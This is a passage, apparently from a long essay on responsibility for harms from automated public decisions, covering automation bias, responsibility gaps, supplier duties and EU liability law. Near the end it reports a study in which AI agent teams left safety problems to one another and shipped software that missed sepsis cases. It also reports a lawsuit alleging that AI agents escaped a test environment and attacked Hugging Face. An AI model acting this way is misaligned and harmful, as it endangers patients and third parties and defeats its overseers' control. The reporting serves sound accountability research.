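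Rojas was talking about AI agents in his own field, not about decisions on benefits. He also wanted to give the agents minimal privileges, and to let them run unsupervised only where an agency had a good framework for managing risk and monitored its networks continuously. At the same conference Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, argued for keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, which leaves the adult responsible for what follows. But other agencies may prefer not to say what Rojas said openly. An agency that loses half its reviewers and keeps the same number of cases must spend half as long on each, leave some unchecked or let a backlog grow, and outsiders can see only the last two.

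### Which remedies have worked

Improving the AI's advice is the remedy with the clearest support. In Los Angeles, caseworkers with chatbots that were 53 to 73 per cent accurate did 8 percentage points better than those working alone, and those with nearly perfect chatbots did 27 points better. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. Overseers had reduced neither by themselves.

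Explanations have a mixed record. Green's review found that they generally did not help people use predictions well and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Showing people how a model works even made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Explanations focused on fairness look more promising. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them in parole decisions and found that they made the decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control how biased the advice was, and they caution that this limits how far the result applies to real systems.

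Laws rely on training more than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Green, automation bias persists even after people have been trained and clearly instructed to verify the system's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, were less prone to automation bias than members of the public and more realistic about AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy may select applicants who are already more careful, so the comparison cannot show how much the training contributed.

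Gosciak and colleagues discuss several changes to the screen. Warnings about a chatbot's limits have had little effect in earlier research and could make staff distrust correct answers too. Confidence scores may increase trust without improving accuracy when people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Quoting the exact rule beside each suggestion, which the researchers are now testing, seems more useful because caseworkers can check the answer themselves, though only if they have time to read the rule.

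An agency might also get more from a tool by giving it to the staff who need it. Two of the Colorado adjudicators said the model often pointed them to topics they would have missed. The quality team strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the model's help, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. Two people are weak evidence, but their results suggest that a tool can help some staff even when its average effect is zero.

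Spain's new version of VioGén no longer has a "no risk" category, and police must enter more information about each woman. Removing the category makes sense, because an officer who reads "low risk" at least knows there is some risk. Data on later attacks will be needed to show whether the new scores are better and whether officers have become more willing to question them.

Any agency could test its own reviewers before relying on them. It could take closed cases whose correct outcome is now known, as Colorado did with past claims, attach wrong recommendations to some of them and see what officials do. Using ordinary cases would be slow, since 200 recommendations from a system with a 5 per cent error rate contain only about ten mistakes. If the agency made 100 of the 200 wrong, it could estimate both *d* and *f* fairly well and then work out what they imply at the system's real error rate.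 It should give officials the same few minutes per file they normally have, and mix the test cases in with routine work, because people who expect every second recommendation to be wrong will check more carefully than usual.

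## Does automation leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

Officials often cannot tell when a system's output is wrong, and it is unfair to blame them for errors they had no real chance to catch. The system's developers may not have been able to foresee those errors. Some harms may then fall into a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they would matter.

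Suppose a benefits authority uses a fraud model that keeps learning from new cases. Officials discover several false claims from one block of flats, and the model begins to treat the block's address as a sign of fraud. A man who has just moved in claims housing support that he is entitled to. The model gives him a high risk score, a caseworker refuses the claim, and he loses the flat.

### Machines that learn on the job

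The debate began with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), whose argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough knowledge and control.
2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they will do in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible for what it does.
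4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias assumes the third step, while later accounts such as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* state it explicitly. Most of his argument concerns the second step. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by telling her in the instructions what to expect. If a man burns his house down with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manual can give the operator this control over a machine whose behaviour keeps changing. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building, and one day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually perform well on average, but not what they will do that morning. Because the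 lifts learn by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable.

Matthias thought that society could not give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot handle tasks like exploring planets. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow came to the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons. As Veluwenkamp summarises his argument, humanitarian law requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in war, so armies must not use an autonomous weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

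One could similarly argue that an authority must not refuse benefits using a system that nobody can answer for. The stakes are usually lower because a court can overturn a refusal but cannot undo a death, although the man who lost his flat may not get it back even if his benefits are eventually paid.

The second step of Matthias's argument is doubtful in a benefits office. The model's developers could have predicted that training it on addresses would sometimes lead it to penalise the neighbours of fraudsters, although nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular block. People can deserve blame for a kind of harm they should have foreseen, even if they could not have known who would suffer it. Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without a proper warning.

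He also had in mind machines that people cannot supervise because the machines work too fast or in places without experts. But the caseworker could have asked the man for his tenancy agreement and waited a few days for it.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that even systems that do not learn can produce them.

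A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm. The developers say they could not foresee what the model would learn, and the caseworker says she could not see why the score was high. If these are good excuses, none of them deserves blame for the man's lost flat. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation.

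A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to one another. For example, the caseworker may be unable to tell the man, or a colleague, why she thought his claim was suspicious. This can happen even if nobody accuses her of anything. The gap also arises among developers who never discuss what the model is for.

A public accountability gap concerns the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum such as a parliament or an ombudsman. If an ombudsman asks about the refusal, the authority may refer her to its supplier, which may say that the model is a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not say why their welfare systems had failed in some American states. When several agencies share data, the man may not know which one to ask about an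 error.

An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A developer may believe that fairness to claimants is the authority's concern, not hers. A manager may know that she ought to check whom the model flags, but have no training to do so, or give in to pressure to reduce fraud.

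Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. The authority could compensate the man without explaining anything to him. A tool that showed the caseworker which factors raised the score would help her explain the refusal, but it would not make the manager check the model.

### Reasons to deny the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, if people can trace a machine's harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, nobody is responsible, and it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. A storm that destroys a house likewise leaves no responsibility gap.

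Others think existing ideas of responsibility are adequate. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that new technology does not undermine the everyday concepts people use to hold one another responsible. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) challenged the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argued that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The head of a benefits agency is in a similar position because she decides whether the fraud model runs, so its refusals depend on her even if she never sees them.

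Some philosophers accept that there may be gaps but doubt that they are a problem. Peter Königs (2022) asks what would be bad about them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though nobody is culpable, and that society accepts this if engineers took all reasonable precautions. They would accept machines on similar terms, provided the risk to each person is as low as technology allows.

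Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this takes for granted a standard of care that people disagree about. Engineers have long-established standards for building a bridge, but it is much less clear what reasonable care requires of someone who builds, buys or runs a learning system. Without such a standard, nobody can say whether the fraud model's developers took enough care.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that lack of knowledge and control is not a problem unique to AI, because cognitive science suggests that people have similar trouble understanding and controlling their own behaviour. If such limits excused everyone involved with the fraud model, they would also excuse much of what caseworkers did before there were any models.

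These arguments are strongest against the claim that there is a culpability gap. Tigard may be right that the man cannot demand a culprit if everyone behaved well. But a public authority refused him money he was legally entitled to, so it still owes him an explanation. If it cannot explain its decision, it has failed in a duty, so a public accountability gap can exist even if nobody is to blame for the original error.

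### From responsibility to control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone.

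The argument over responsibility gaps depends on how a gap is defined. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines one as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Such a mismatch is possible because a strong intuition can be wrong. The mismatch can also be partial. For example, the theories might support only a mild rebuke for the developers when someone loses a home, while most people feel that the loss calls for much more.

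Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think philosophers see responsibility gaps where there are none because they make three mistakes. First, these philosophers forget that a harm can be a blameless accident. Second, they overlook people who are indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because he got into the car. With machines, these people are often "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who may have been nowhere near the harm. Third, they compare machines with adults. Sparrow, for example, observed that a human soldier who did what an autonomous weapon did would be charged with a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the machine is more like a young child, who is not blameworthy either.

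Ignorance can also be someone's fault. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* uses Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which a person culpably worsens her own knowledge. An authority commits one if it signs a contract that prevents it from inspecting its own fraud model, and it can hardly use its ignorance of the model's faults as an excuse afterwards. But the paper, which is about hospitals, adds that refusing an opaque system also has a drawback, because people remain subject to their own biases and limits. An authority may therefore have a reasonable case for using a model it does not fully understand, but not for failing to test it.

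According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the real problem is a "control gap", a term from their earlier paper *The risks of autonomous machines*. An agent has a control gap if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. The test is whether the agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver does so even if he gets home safely, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun blinds her does not. The people who enable a machine have a duty to close its control gaps.

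An authority can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. Suppose it decides that the model and its reviewers may wrongly refuse no more than one eligible claimant in 1,000. If a trial on 10,000 eligible claimants produces 80 wrong refusals instead of the permitted ten, the authority has found a control gap and must fix it, even if it can't say who would be to blame. This approach is less useful to the man after he has lost his flat, because it explains what went wrong with the model but not who let it run, which he also wants to know.

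In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. If the authority kept no record of who allowed the model to use addresses, the man faces an epistemic gap, which better records would help to close. If the caseworker must answer for refusals but only the supplier can change the model, control is misaligned, and this would remain true even with perfect records.

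### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but thinks some of these gaps are good because of tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. For example, a doctor may have only one ventilator for two patients who need it. People may tell themselves that the choice was not really tragic, make it and live with the distress, or pass it to someone else. Passing it on usually just moves the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but people benefit fully only if they do not then look for a human to blame.

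An authority with ten flats for forty equally needy families faces a tragic choice. If a reliable system picked the ten families, no official would have to feel that she had made the other thirty homeless. Danaher would allow this only for tragic choices and only with a system that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

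The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for it. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the outcome is painful. Two farmers who disagree about a shared field may do best to let an arbitrator divide it, and they are then not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line.

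The comparison works less well for a public authority. Both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, but the forty families had no say in the choice of system. Elected politicians also hold office partly to make hard choices and defend them in public. And wrongly refusing a benefit is not usually a tragic choice. The law entitled the man to housing support, and the authority had no competing duty to refuse it.

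### Three things that resemble a gap

Even if true responsibility gaps exist, an authority may claim one where there is none. Three other situations can look much like a gap to the person who was harmed.

In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to a harm that each person's share may seem too small to account for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in a 1980 article about public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s, since teams and companies build software together and often reuse one another's code. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI always comes down either to many hands or to the responsibility of a group as a whole. If so, AI worsens a problem that large organisations already had.

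In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, people blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame for its failures, although operators typically have no say in the system's design, as Danaher notes about driverless cars. According to an article on AIhub, operators also prevent many failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, and the system then gets the credit for being reliable. For example, a caseworker might correct forty bad scores without anyone noticing, then be disciplined for missing the next one.

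The third is agency laundering, a term used by the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. Someone with power over a decision attributes it to a system and so hides her own part in it. Laundering lets a powerful person avoid blame, unlike a crumple zone, where a powerless person takes it. If the public believes her, the system becomes what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink.

The same wrongly refused claim could fit any of these descriptions, depending on what an inquiry found.

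| What the inquiry finds | What it is | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The authority tested the model for unfair patterns, watched it closely and gave the caseworker time and evidence, but a fault that nobody could reasonably have expected got through | A true culpability gap, or, as Tigard would say, an accident | Nobody deserves blame, but the authority owes the man an explanation and his money |
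| An analyst left addresses in the data despite some doubts, a manager shortened the trial to meet a deadline, and the caseworker did not ask for the tenancy agreement | Many hands | Each of them in part, and the authority as a whole |
| The authority disciplined the caseworker, who had seven minutes for the file and could not see why the score was high | A moral crumple zone | Those who set her workload and decided what she could see |
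| The head of the agency said that "the model refused the claim", although she had told staff to refuse every claim with a high score | Agency laundering | The head of the agency |

Several rows can apply to the same case. The manager who shortened the trial might blame the caseworker, while the head of the agency blames the model.

The first row applies only when a lot has gone right, so true culpability gaps are probably rare in benefits administration. An inquiry has to ask both whether everyone has an excuse and where each excuse came from. If the caseworker had no time because a manager doubled her workload, the manager may be responsible. In the Dutch, Australian and Michigan scandals, people with some power over the system had reason to know of its faults before it stopped.

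When nobody is at fault, the man need not bear the loss himself. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A public authority can easily share the cost this way, because it can pay compensation without first finding someone to blame.

### Many hands among machines

Authorities may soon give work to teams of AI agents that divide it among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to put safety ahead of cost.

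In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's software caught. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to analyse the agents' transcripts and find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did notice. Some treated the problem as another agent's job. Across all the models tested, the gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points but fell to about four once the researchers took these three behaviours into account. They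 call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

The evidence from a second task was weaker. The agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the teams' programs generally recommended more misinformation. Agents in teams again tended to leave problems alone, but this explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. All five were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

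In the sepsis task, telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The experiment measured how agents behave, so its results don't directly show who deserves blame in a benefits office. The safety lead had a role but was no more answerable than the other agents. The study also doesn't show that human teams would respond to the same remedies, or that officials feel less responsible when they supervise many agents.

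The study found that a model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave, which makes it harder for officials to claim that they could not have foreseen a team's failures. Suppose an authority tests one agent on housing claims, finds it careful, and then deploys nine copies without testing them together. If they miss a claimant's tenancy agreement because each leaves it to another, the authority cannot easily say that it had no reason to expect this.

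### Can an official volunteer to answer?

If nobody is responsible for the refusal, perhaps someone could choose to be. Suppose the head of the fraud unit writes to the man to say she will answer for what happened, although she did nothing wrong.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued that people can choose to become answerable for harm caused by AI. A patient makes it permissible for a surgeon to operate just by saying that she consents. Similarly, a person might make herself answerable for the harm by declaring that she is, even after it has occurred. Kiener rejected a stronger proposal, by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, that military commanders should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do.

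One objection is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for what she could not control, even if she offers to take responsibility. This is a good objection to volunteering for blame, because if the head of the unit did nothing wrong, she cannot make herself blameworthy by saying she is, just as an innocent person who confesses to a crime does not become guilty. The objection is weaker against answerability, because explaining a decision, apologising for it and getting it corrected is a much lighter burden than punishment. New managers often do this for their predecessors' mistakes without anyone thinking them at fault.

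Volunteering to take responsibility can still be unfair. A junior caseworker might offer to answer for the model because her manager expects her to, which would make her a moral crumple zone with her apparent consent. If taking responsibility works like consent, it should count only when the person is free to refuse and knows what she is taking on. She also needs access to the records, so that she can explain the decision to the man, and the power to reopen his claim.

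An offer to take responsibility may also protect other people from scrutiny. If the head of the agency takes "full responsibility" and the inquiry ends there, nobody learns that a manager shortened the trial. Kiener has since argued, in *AI and Responsibility*, that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because many people can be answerable for the same harm. On that view, the others remain answerable even if one person offers to take responsibility.

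A duty to explain is better than relying on a volunteer, even a sincere and well-informed one, because the man's chance of an explanation would otherwise depend on whether someone in the agency felt brave or guilty enough to come forward. An authority can avoid this by naming someone before it switches the model on and making the role part of her job.

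## What do developers and suppliers owe?

An authority can name an official in advance to answer for a fraud model, but she can explain only what she can find out about it. If a company built the model, what she can find out depends largely on that company, which chose the training data, ran the tests and designed the screen where caseworkers see the score. The company has both moral and legal duties to her and to claimants, and the two do not match very well.

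### Making it possible to do the job

Goodin calls the forward-looking duty to see to it that an outcome comes about "task responsibility". Sattlegger and colleagues explain that meeting it takes more than performing certain actions, and more than the outcome happening to occur. A clerk who must pay benefits on Friday has not met her responsibility if she presses the right button but the money never arrives, or if it arrives only because a colleague noticed her mistake.

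People also have what van den Hoven calls meta-task responsibility, which is like the pilot's duty to check her aircraft before take-off. If the clerk must make the correct payments on Friday, she and the other relevant people must do what they can before Friday to ensure that she will be able to, and must not do anything that would prevent her.

The people who design the caseworker's software are among those others. If she must refuse only invalid claims, they must design it so that she can find out whether a claim is valid. Delivering a product that works as described is not enough, because a score can be as accurate as the supplier promised and still give her no way to recognise the claims it gets wrong.

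Sattlegger and colleagues divide these responsibilities into five duties, which they apply to the Dutch childcare model. The duties fit a company that sells a fraud model equally well.

| Duty | What it requires | For a company that sells a fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | See to it that the intended result comes about | The model finds false claims as reliably as the company promised |
| Negative task | See to it that nobody comes to harm in the process | The model does not flag honest people because of their nationality or address |
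| Self-monitoring | Make sure a suitable process exists, check it from time to time and change it if it stops working | The company measures errors after delivery and after each retraining |
| Supervisory | See to it that other people act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way | Managers check that engineers and subcontractors have tested the model properly |
| Meta-task | See to it that conditions allow people to do their tasks, and to do them without harm | Caseworkers can see the evidence, know the model's typical mistakes and can set the score aside |

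These duties can conflict. If the company lowers the score at which a claim counts as high-risk, the model will catch more fraud but also flag more honest claimants. It can also be unclear who has a duty. Sattlegger and colleagues assign the supervisory duty to the Dutch managers in one place and to the developers in another, so it would help if a company wrote down who holds it.

### A divided verdict on the Dutch designers

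The designers of the Dutch model were civil servants. Sattlegger and colleagues find that these designers failed in several duties by including nationality in the model, letting it retrain itself without enough human understanding, and leaving reviewers dependent on its output. But the researchers conclude that it would be unfair and ineffective to hold the designers morally responsible.

Sattlegger and colleagues' reason is that people higher up had undermined the designers' own freedom and knowledge. Ministers wanted the benefits administration to "operate like a machine". The cabinet had cut the tax authority's budget, and the social affairs ministry pressed it to pay for enforcement out of repayments and fines. Nobody had assigned responsibilities clearly at the start, so the researchers could not trace them to individuals afterwards. They assigned duties to departments instead, although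 they hold that only human beings can be morally responsible.

The verdict is consistent, since someone can breach a duty without deserving blame. But clearing the designers of blame goes further than the evidence. Pressure to save money is not coercion, and the designers knew that they had included nationality. Other staff in the department objected to the harsh recovery procedure, though unsuccessfully. As Sattlegger and colleagues acknowledge, the official reports rarely distinguish one person's part from another's. This is a good reason to withhold judgement about particular designers, but not to excuse all of them.

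They leave private suppliers to future research. A company cannot use quite the same excuse, because it can turn down a contract more easily than a civil servant can refuse a minister. But it usually knows less about the claimants and the law, so suppliers tend to cite their distance and ignorance instead.

### Unforeseen uses

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks invoices by how likely they are to contain mistakes, and a benefits office uses it to rank claimants. If the company clearly stated the intended use and had no reason to expect the new one, the office is responsible for the change. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a body that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

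A company that sells a fraud model to benefits offices has a much weaker excuse when it says it did not foresee what busy caseworkers would do with the scores. It should expect some staff to treat a high score as proof, and if it never asks how its clients use the scores, it is to blame for not knowing.

What counts as unforeseen also changes over time. If several clients report that staff refuse every claim with a score above 80, the company has to assume that the next client's staff may do the same. Privacy law may prevent the company from seeing the case files, which limits its own monitoring, but it can still ask clients for error rates and tell all of them about a fault that one has found.

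### Distant general-purpose models

Schmitz and Bryson observe that AI increasingly comes from a few global providers whose models serve many purposes. Suppose a local software firm sells a housing office an assistant that runs on one of these models. The model's developer knows nothing about the housing office or its rules. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to make sure that each claimant gets the right decision.

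But only the developer knows how it trained the model and what it changed in the latest version. Say the office uses the assistant to summarise 10,000 letters a month, and 1 per cent of the summaries leave out a fact that matters to the claim. If a new version raises the rate to 3 per cent, the number of faulty summaries goes from 100 to 300 a month. The office and the software firm may not notice if the developer replaces the old version without telling them.

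The developer should therefore disclose known weaknesses, give notice of changes and keep the old version available while clients test the new one. The software firm should test the assistant on real housing letters, and the office should make sure caseworkers can open the originals. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on these models documentation of their capabilities and limits, but it does not guarantee that this information reaches the caseworker.

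### Faults that the client specified

In Michigan, averaging wages over a quarter was the agency's established practice, so the suppliers of MiDAS could argue that any software following it did what the client wanted. This is a stronger excuse than distance, because a public authority has the legal power to interpret its own rules, and a supplier that quietly programmed its own interpretation would be taking over the authority's job.

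A supplier that notices a fault can tell the client, though, rather than correct it secretly. Under the GDPR, a company that processes personal data on an authority's behalf must immediately tell the authority if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. There is a good moral case for extending this duty to other serious faults, such as a formula that treats seasonal workers as if they had earned the same amount every month.

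The warning has to reach somebody who can act on it. If the head of the agency reads it and decides to go ahead, she bears most of the blame for what follows, but the supplier may still share some of the blame if the harm is obvious and serious.

A contract can give a supplier a task without making it right to carry out that task. Sattlegger and colleagues repeat an example of this distinction from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Adolf Eichmann had the task of organising the transport of Jews to concentration camps, but that did not give him a moral obligation to do it, and he may have been obliged to prevent the transports. Nothing in benefits administration compares with this, but the same reasoning applies to smaller wrongs.

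### How much control and knowledge?

These replies suggest that the supplier's position should be judged separately for each kind of responsibility. The following standards seem reasonable for a company that supplies a system to a public authority.

| Kind of responsibility | Control the supplier must have | Knowledge the supplier must have |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Its work contributed to the harm | None |
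| Task and meta-task duties | It can change the design, warn the client or decline the work | What competent testing for the intended use would reveal |
| Answerability | It made the choices in question and has access to the records | Why it made them and what its tests showed |
| Blameworthiness | It had a real chance to prevent the harm, if only by warning or refusing | It knew of the risk, or would have known if it had taken reasonable care |
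| Strict product liability | It made the defective product or sold it under its own name | None, although it may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect |

By these standards, secrecy increases a supplier's responsibility. If only the company can inspect the model and change its indicators, it has most of the relevant knowledge and control, so it cannot fairly leave the blame to the caseworker. A company that hands over the code, the test results and the right to modify the model gives up some control. It is then less responsible if the authority later retrains the model badly, though it still has to explain the version it delivered.

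### Is a refused benefit "damage"?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

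The Directive does not cover a wrongly refused benefit, so it would probably not help the man who lost his flat after a fraud model gave him a high score because of his address. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, and a wrongly refused benefit is an economic loss.

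If the man became clinically depressed after losing his home, he might have a claim for the illness and the earnings it cost him. He would still have to show that the model was defective, which under the Directive means that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A court may doubt whether an inaccurate score makes software unsafe. The supplier might also argue that the score is information, which the preamble says is not a product, although the software that calculates it is one. The caseworker's mistake would not by itself clear the supplier, because under the Directive a manufacturer remains liable when somebody else also contributed to the harm.

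The Directive fits policing better. If a company's software wrongly rated a woman at low risk from her partner and he killed her, her death would clearly count as damage under the Directive, though her family would still have to prove the defect and its role in her death. A model that an authority writes for its own use, as the Dutch department did, would probably fall outside the Directive, which covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity.

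The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to claims under national rules that require fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The proposal covered more than injury and property damage, so it could have helped people claim for lost income or discrimination where national law allows compensation for them. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

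The man can still sue under national negligence law, but many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss. The GDPR is more promising because it provides compensation for financial and non-financial damage. But a company that processes data for an authority is liable under the GDPR only if it breached its own duties or departed from the authority's lawful instructions. His simplest remedy is to challenge the refusal and claim the unpaid benefit from the authority, which may then try to recover its costs from the supplier.

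### Contracts, indemnities and trade secrets

Whether the authority can recover any money from the supplier depends mainly on the contract. Suppliers often agree to an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the client for certain claims, but limit the total. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 3,000 people, and reopening their cases and compensating them costs the authority €2,000 per person, or €6 million in total, on top of the benefits it owed them anyway. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fee of €500,000, the public pays the other €5.5 million.

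An indemnity moves money between the authority and the supplier but does not give the claimant an explanation. If the authority promises to reimburse the supplier, the indemnity may also weaken the supplier's motive to be careful. A supplier that takes its meta-task responsibility seriously would also agree to terms that let officials do their work, such as access to test results, notice of changes and help explaining a disputed decision.

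Public bodies can draw on existing guidance when drafting such terms. The 2025 version of the EU's model clauses for buying AI requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The clauses leave limits on liability to the main contract, where the parties also settle the price. In memorandum M-25-22, the White House budget office tells US federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for example by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere.

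Trade secrecy is often the hardest term to settle. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from copying its model, but officials and claimants may need to know how the model works to contest a result. A dispute in Houston, Texas, shows how a court can protect both interests. The school district used secret software from SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, and said the proper remedy would be for the district to stop using secret scores in decisions about teachers' jobs.

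The EU's Court of Justice chose a different compromise in 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit agency. If a company cites trade secrecy when a person asks for an explanation, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This rule is more useful to someone who needs to know why a system rejected her than the Houston approach, which protects people only by removing the system.

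Schmitz and Bryson warn that believing AI cannot be transparent may be self-fulfilling. Digital systems do not automatically keep the records that accountability requires. An authority that assumes such records are impossible will not ask for them, and may then buy a system that cannot produce them.

### California and OpenAI

A November 2026 lawsuit bears directly on what a developer can foresee. It concerns an incident that July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

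The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet removed safeguards for testing and ran the tests in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

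If these allegations are true, Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines does little to excuse OpenAI, because the company had reason to expect this kind of attack even if it could not predict the target.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The second point may help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as others in the industry, but it also makes the risk harder to call unforeseeable.

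The dispute also concerns answerability, since the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. A company can owe a regulator a proper explanation before anyone has shown that it did anything wrong.

Even if California wins, its suit would not be an easy model for a benefits claimant. The harm happened during the developer's own tests, and no public authority chose the use or set the agents' instructions. California is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks an injunction and civil penalties, so no injured individual has to prove a loss. Florida made more familiar liability claims when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*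 (2026). A ruling on those two counts could clarify how far American law treats such software like a defective product, but it would not settle the European question.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

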